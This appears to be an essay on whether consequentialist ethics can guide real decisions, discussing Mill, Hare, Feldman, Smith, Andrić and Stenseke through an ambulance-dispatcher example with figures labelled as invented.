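The argument applies to more than utilitarianism. In *True and Useful* (2012), the philosopher Fred Feldman called the difficulty the implementability problem, and he thought it affected any theory that gives weight to facts an agent may not know. *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012), a blog post on Feldman's article, adds that any plausible theory surely gives weight to such facts. Ross's theory, for example, gives weight to promises, and the dispatcher may not know about her colleague's promise.

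It also matters whether "fails" means that the theory is false or only less useful. *The value of practical usefulness* accepts that a moral theory may be better in one respect if it helps people decide, but denies that this is a reason to believe it. Similarly, leaving half the streets off a map makes it easier to read, but the streets still exist. Critics can reply that the comparison fails because guiding people is part of morality's purpose, whereas streets exist whether or not anyone uses them. Even if the critics are right, a theory might guide people indirectly.

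### Mill's almanack

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reply in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that there is no time before acting to weigh an act's effects on general happiness. Mill answered that there had been ample time, namely the whole past of the human species, in which people had learned what murder and theft lead to. He argued that navigation is likewise based on astronomy, even though sailors can't stop to calculate the Nautical Almanack (yearly tables of the future positions of the sun, moon and stars) and instead take it to sea already calculated.

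The comparison between moral rules and navigation tables is weaker for unfamiliar choices and distant effects. Astronomers calculated the tables from known laws, and a captain with a bad table would soon notice that his ship was in the wrong place. But nobody derived the rule against breaking promises by calculating all the effects of broken promises, and people can't correct their rules for effects that nobody has lived long enough to observe.

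Henry Sidgwick later stated the principle that people need not consciously aim at the end that provides the criterion of rightness. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) presents this as a reply to F. H. Bradley, who complained in 1876 that utilitarians would have to work out every case afresh, which would be "the death of morality". Pettit also quotes the jurist John Austin, who denied that any sound utilitarian expected a lover to "kiss his mistress with an eye to a common weal". Pettit argues that the love someone gives by acting from loving care is one of the act's consequences, so a lover who stopped to evaluate the kiss could destroy some of its value.

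In a 1971 article, R. Eugene Bales explicitly distinguished two ways to understand act-utilitarianism: as an account of what makes acts right, or as a procedure for making decisions. If it is only an account of what makes acts right, its failure as a procedure doesn't refute it. Similarly, a metal is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, but a jeweller tests a ring with acid rather than by counting protons. The number of protons still matters to the jeweller because it explains why the acid test works and why some alloys can give a false result.

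In 1984, Peter Railton gave an example of a life guided in this way. Juan and Linda are a married couple who live in different cities and usually meet every other week. When Linda seems low, Juan pays for an extra trip, although the fare could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip may be the wrong act by the consequentialist criterion. Yet Juan might do less good over his whole life if he were the sort of person who would have stayed at home and sent the money. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that does good overall but doesn't insist on any particular way of making decisions, and would change his habits if he learned that they did harm.

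These replies show that the second premise is too strong, because an agent can be guided by a theory without applying it directly. But the sailor has good evidence that the almanack is accurate, and anyone who follows a rule instead of applying a theory directly needs some evidence that the rule tends to pick out acts that are right under the theory. A dispatch centre can get this evidence for survival after an emergency call, but nobody has it for effects over the next thousand years. The replies therefore work well if the agent only lacks time, and much less well if nobody has the knowledge needed to develop reliable rules.

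### The archangel and the prole

R. M. Hare developed the reply into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned and feel strongly about. At the critical level, they choose these principles, and settle conflicts between them, by working out which would do the most good. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would need only the critical level. He also imagined a "prole", who has those weaknesses to an extreme degree and can only follow intuition. Hare thought everyone is a mixture of the two, in proportions that vary between people and over time.

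Each person then has to decide when to think like each. To know whether critical thinking would improve a decision, the dispatcher would need some idea of what she would conclude from it. Hare thought philosophy couldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how far each of us can trust our own thinking and character. He was wary of critical thinking under pressure, when people lack information and easily persuade themselves that their own case is an exception.

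Some invented figures show why his caution can make sense. Suppose the dispatcher's card gives the wrong answer for one call in a hundred. She spots 90 per cent of these exceptions, but she also mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary calls for exceptions. In 10,000 calls, she departs from the card rightly 90 times and wrongly 495 times. Her departures do more good than always following the card only if a right one gains more than five and a half times as much as a wrong one loses. If she mistook only 0.5 per cent of ordinary calls for exceptions, she would make about 50 wrong departures, and watching for exceptions would be worthwhile even if a right departure gained only as much as a wrong one lost.

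So an agent can tell whether to trust the card without fully evaluating the call, if she knows how often people like her are right when they think they have found an exception. Her employer can learn this from past calls, but only for exceptions that someone can later recognise.

Two-level theories also face a psychological difficulty. The prole's principles work because people feel that breaking a promise is wrong, but the archangel regards that feeling as a useful device. If someone moves between these views, the feeling may weaken just when she needs it. Sidgwick considered a more drastic solution, in which only a few people know the utilitarian criterion and everyone else follows ordinary morality. This could produce good results, but most people could not learn the real reasons for their rules or object to them.

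### Judging rules instead of acts

Rule consequentialism brings human limits into its criterion of right and wrong. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), held that an act is wrong if the best moral code forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it, after allowing for what it would take to teach it.

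On this view, a simple code can be the best one. Suppose that dispatchers who always applied a five-rule card correctly would save 90 per cent of the patients an ideal dispatcher could save, and that with a forty-rule card they would save 98 per cent. Real dispatchers apply the short card correctly on 95 per cent of calls and the long one on 80 per cent, and save nobody when they make a mistake. They therefore save 85.5 per cent with the short card and 78.4 per cent with the long one. On this view, a dispatcher who follows the short card acts rightly, even when following the long card would have saved someone else.

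J. J. C. Smart called it rule worship to obey a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good, such as saving a life. A rule consequentialist could add an exception for such cases, but if she added one for every case in which breaking a rule does more good, she would in effect be left with act consequentialism. She can justify stopping earlier because people have to learn each exception, remember it and recognise when it applies. Beyond some point, another exception causes more mistakes than it prevents.

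The criterion remains very hard to apply. Even twenty candidate rules can be combined into more than a million possible codes, and each comparison requires predicting how a whole society would develop. Nobody has done this, so people who follow sensible rules don't know whether those rules belong to the ideal code. A rule consequentialist therefore still needs to separate the criterion from the decision procedure, as Bales did for acts.

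Nilekani (2022), in *Second order consequentialism*, drops the assumption that the best thing to adopt is a code of rules. He thinks people should adopt whatever moral principles would have the best consequences if they adopted them. These might include one theory for dealing with strangers and another for friends, or different standards for small decisions and for catastrophes. This makes the choice more flexible, but anyone looking for the best principles has even more options to compare.

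### Does expected value make the theory practical?

Many utilitarians say that an agent who can't tell which act will have the best outcome should choose the one with the highest expected value. Feldman (2006) argued in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that this makes the problem worse.

He used a case from Frank Jackson. Dr Jill has a patient, John, and three possible treatments, A, B and C. She knows that one of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. B would certainly cure him, but with uncomfortable side effects.

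| Choice | Possible value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Treatment B | +75 | 75 |
| Treatment C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No treatment | −50 | −50 |

B has the highest expected value, and most people would recommend it. But Feldman pointed out that whoever drew up the table had already done nearly all the work. A real Dr Jill would have to list all her options and every possible outcome of each, then find the value and probability of every outcome, before doing any arithmetic. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and she could also combine them, which gives about 288 million pairs alone. If she considered only single drugs, with a thousand possible outcomes each, she would need 24 million values and as many probabilities. Writing down one value and its probability every second, without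 sleeping, would take her about nine months.

Feldman called this task "double-daunting". Dr Jill needs to know one future for each option to compare actual outcomes, but she needs to consider every future that her evidence leaves open to calculate expected values. He argued that using her own opinions instead of objective values and probabilities wouldn't help, because she has no opinion about most outcomes. For example, she has never thought about how good it would be if John recovered and had another child who grew up to be a dictator.

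This is convincing against anyone who thinks that full expected-value calculations are easy. But the new task is different in kind as well as longer. Dr Jill can't work out whether A is the fatal drug just by thinking, because she lacks the necessary information. On the usual view, which Feldman accepted, the probability of an outcome given her evidence depends only on that evidence. Moving to expected value therefore replaces the problem of missing information with a huge amount of computation, at least where the evidence fixes a probability.

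Some utilitarians accept rough estimates in place of the full calculation. Feldman replied that, if guessing is allowed, people might as well guess which act will have the best outcome. His own example undermines this reply. Dr Jill knows that B won't have the best outcome, since one of A and C would do better. If she guesses which act is actually best, she will pick one of those two and have an even chance of killing John. A very rough estimate of expected value leads her to B. So using expected value improves her decision, even though it doesn't give her a complete procedure.

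Feldman also rejected the weaker claim that people avoid blame by choosing the act with the highest expected value. In one of his examples, a drunk doctor keeps making mistakes in his calculations, gives up and hands the patient the first bottle in the drawer, which happens to have the highest expected value. Another doctor calculates carefully and checks his work twice, but solar radiation makes his calculator malfunction and he prescribes a different treatment. We would blame the drunk doctor and not the careful one. Feldman thought that, depending on the circumstances, people who don't know what to do may avoid blame by asking an expert, following conventional morality or even tossing a coin. He thought they should calculate when they have few options, reliable figures and plenty of time, but that this is rare.

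### Can people have a duty they don't know how to fulfil?

A different argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can": people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), Howard-Snyder compared producing the best consequences with beating Anatoly Karpov, the former world chess champion. At least one series of moves would beat him, and she is able to make each move in it. But she can't beat him, because she doesn't know which series that is. In the same way, she argued, we can't produce the best consequences available to us, so it is false that we always ought to.

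Erik Carlson answered with the example of a safe that opens only if someone dials 448-961-5237. You don't know the combination, but you can dial any ten digits, so you can dial those. Since dialling them would open the safe, in a sense you can open it. Andrić (2016) objected that this makes people far too powerful. You can press any sequence of keys on a keyboard, so on Carlson's account you could write an article explaining how to cure AIDS. Most people would say that you can't, and if you could, ordinary morality would surely require you to.

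Andrić still thought Howard-Snyder's argument failed. He took objective consequentialism to state what makes an act obligatory, without adding a duty to "produce the best consequences". If a certain series of moves would have the best results, the novice's duty is to make those moves, and she can. She doesn't know this is her duty, but "ought implies can" doesn't require her to know it.

The same reply protects theories based on rights. Suppose you open a door and injure someone behind it, though you had every reason to think nobody was there. According to Andrić, such a theory can include a duty not to open the door, because you could have left it closed. It shouldn't include a separate duty not to injure the person, since you didn't know how to avoid doing so.

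On this account, an agent can do the right act even when finding it is an NP-hard problem. If one of the dispatcher's 6.6 billion billion plans for twenty calls is the best, the crew can drive that route as easily as any other, although it is hard to find. Objective consequentialism is then consistent with the principle that ought implies can, but the novice at the chessboard still has no idea what to do. Andrić acknowledged that this original objection about guidance remains.

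Eric Wiland raised a further problem for objective consequentialism in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005). He argued that people have so many options that, whatever you do, something else you could have done would almost certainly have had better consequences. Objective consequentialism therefore implies that nearly everything anyone does is wrong. For example, with thirty keys, a person can type a page of 2,000 characters in about 10²⁹⁵⁴ ways. If any of those pages would save more lives than the one she types, then on this theory she has acted wrongly.

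A consequentialist can accept this and stop giving the word "wrong" much importance. She can rank acts by how much good they do, so that sending the ambulance to the man is much better than leaving it in the garage, even if neither is the best possible act. She then needs a separate explanation of which shortfalls deserve blame. Without one, she would put the dispatcher who failed to type out a cure for cancer in the same category as one who hung up on a child.

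### Holly Smith's decision guides

If people can't apply a criterion directly, somebody has to provide procedures to go with it. In *Making Morality Work* (2018), Smith asked what such procedures should be like for any kind of moral theory. The review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three obstacles she found to using a moral theory: error, ignorance and uncertainty. A dispatcher is in error if she is convinced that the man lives in Mill Lane when he lives in Mill Road. She is ignorant if she has no idea whether anyone is hurt on the ring road. She is uncertain if she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the man's pain comes from his heart.

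Error is the easiest to overlook, because it doesn't stop an agent from reaching a decision. The dispatcher can apply the rule "send help to the man" without hesitation and still get the wrong result.

Smith considered three responses. The pragmatic response is to change the theory until people can use it, for example by making it a duty to do whatever one believes will have the best consequences. Anyone who knows what she believes can follow that, but it makes the trip to Mill Lane the right act. The austere response is to keep the theory and deny that it has to be usable. Smith rejected both in favour of a hybrid with two tiers. The top tier states what makes acts right, and the lower tier contains a coordinated set of decision guides for people who can't apply the top tier directly. The guides are ranked, and the agent uses the best one she can apply.

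The invented guides in the table show how this could work for the dispatcher under a consequentialist code and under a code of duties.

| What she can work out | Guide for a consequentialist | Guide for a deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| Which option meets the criterion | Choose it | Choose it |
| Probabilities and values | Choose the highest expected value | Multiply the seriousness of each possible wrong by its probability, and choose the lowest total |
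| A rough order, without figures | Avoid the option with the worst likely result | Avoid the option most likely to involve a grave wrong |
| Only what she hears on the telephone | Follow the card | Treat anything that sounds like a promise as one |

Such a set helps with ignorance and uncertainty because the agent can nearly always use some guide in it. It can't remove error, because she may misread a guide or misjudge which one she can apply. A dispatcher who is proud of her mental arithmetic, for example, may try to calculate expected values when she would have done better with the card.

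*Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures*, a second post on the same blog, describes Smith and Feldman as taking an "instruction manual" approach, in which they look for a procedure that nearly anyone can follow, however confused they are.

The post (2012) quotes a passage in which Smith looked for a type of duty to which the agent has "infallible access" when deciding. That is probably too much to ask, since a person who is confused enough can misapply any instruction. A dispatch centre, for example, can manage with guides that trained staff nearly always apply correctly.

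Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argued that no moral theory is usable by everyone, even by people who know all the moral facts. Someone can know what a theory requires and still ask whether to do it, and he thought no further moral fact could settle this. He suggested that the question of what to do may not be a question of fact at all. If he is right, every theory fails the strictest test of usability, so failing it can't be a reason to prefer one theory to another. The dispatcher's difficulty is more ordinary, because she has already decided to help whoever needs it most and wants to know who that is.

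### Can limits on computing limit what morality demands?

Stenseke went further than Smith and proposed a limit on moral theories themselves, which he called the Moral Tractability Thesis. It holds that moral behaviour, problem solving and thought must be computationally tractable on some reasonable model of the human mind.

Stenseke used a looser definition of "tractable" than usual, called fixed-parameter tractability. A problem meets this definition if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, as long as some other feature of the problem stays small. For example, a computer can make predictions with a Bayesian network of thousands of yes-or-no facts if the network's treewidth is 3, but not if it is 60. On Stenseke's thesis, people could therefore solve some moral problems that are NP-hard in general, provided that the relevant feature stays small.

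The thesis is plausible as a claim about psychology. If a theory of how people judge right and wrong requires more computing than any brain could do, the theory is wrong. Stenseke also wanted to use the thesis to judge moral theories. He argued that if a theory is supposed to guide an agent, the problems it sets should be tractable with that agent's resources, and that philosophers should revise the theory if they aren't.

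A consequentialist who offers only a criterion, and leaves guidance to a card or to Smith's lower tier, can accept Stenseke's thesis without changing the criterion. She only has to make sure that the card is tractable. The thesis would refute her criterion only if a criterion must itself guide action, which Bales and Railton denied.

Tractability is also an imperfect test of whether a person can follow a theory, because it ignores missing facts and deadlines. If one of the callers has hung up, the dispatcher can't tell who is most seriously ill and send the ambulance there, even if the comparison would be easy with all the facts.

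Limits on computing are more likely to affect what people can demand of each other. Pettit distinguishes the option that would do the most good from the one an agent is obliged to choose. On his view, the best option isn't obligatory if it is so burdensome that we would be unwilling to blame someone for not taking it. He doesn't mention computing, but the same reasoning could cover the burden of working out what to do. Suppose a dispatcher finds a plan that saves four people in the minute she has, while a computer could have found one that saves five. She has done all that anyone could ask of her, even though the other plan was better.

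It makes sense for computing limits to reduce her obligations but not to change the value of the outcomes. If her limits also determined which plan was better, her plan would already be the best one. The fifth patient's death would then count as no loss, and the dispatch centre would have no moral reason to buy the computer.

An agent's obligations can't shrink with every limit on her abilities. Otherwise people could escape duties by refusing to learn, and a dispatch centre could excuse its dispatchers' mistakes by never training them. To judge an agent fairly, we have to consider what she could reasonably have done beforehand to become more capable, and who was responsible for that preparation.

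Stenseke suggested that the thesis could help with such judgements by separating moral failings from failures of competence. After a bad night, a reviewer could ask what it would have taken to find the better choice. The dispatcher isn't to blame for missing it if finding it would have taken a search through billions of billions of plans, but she may be if she only needed to ask the colleague at the next desk one question.
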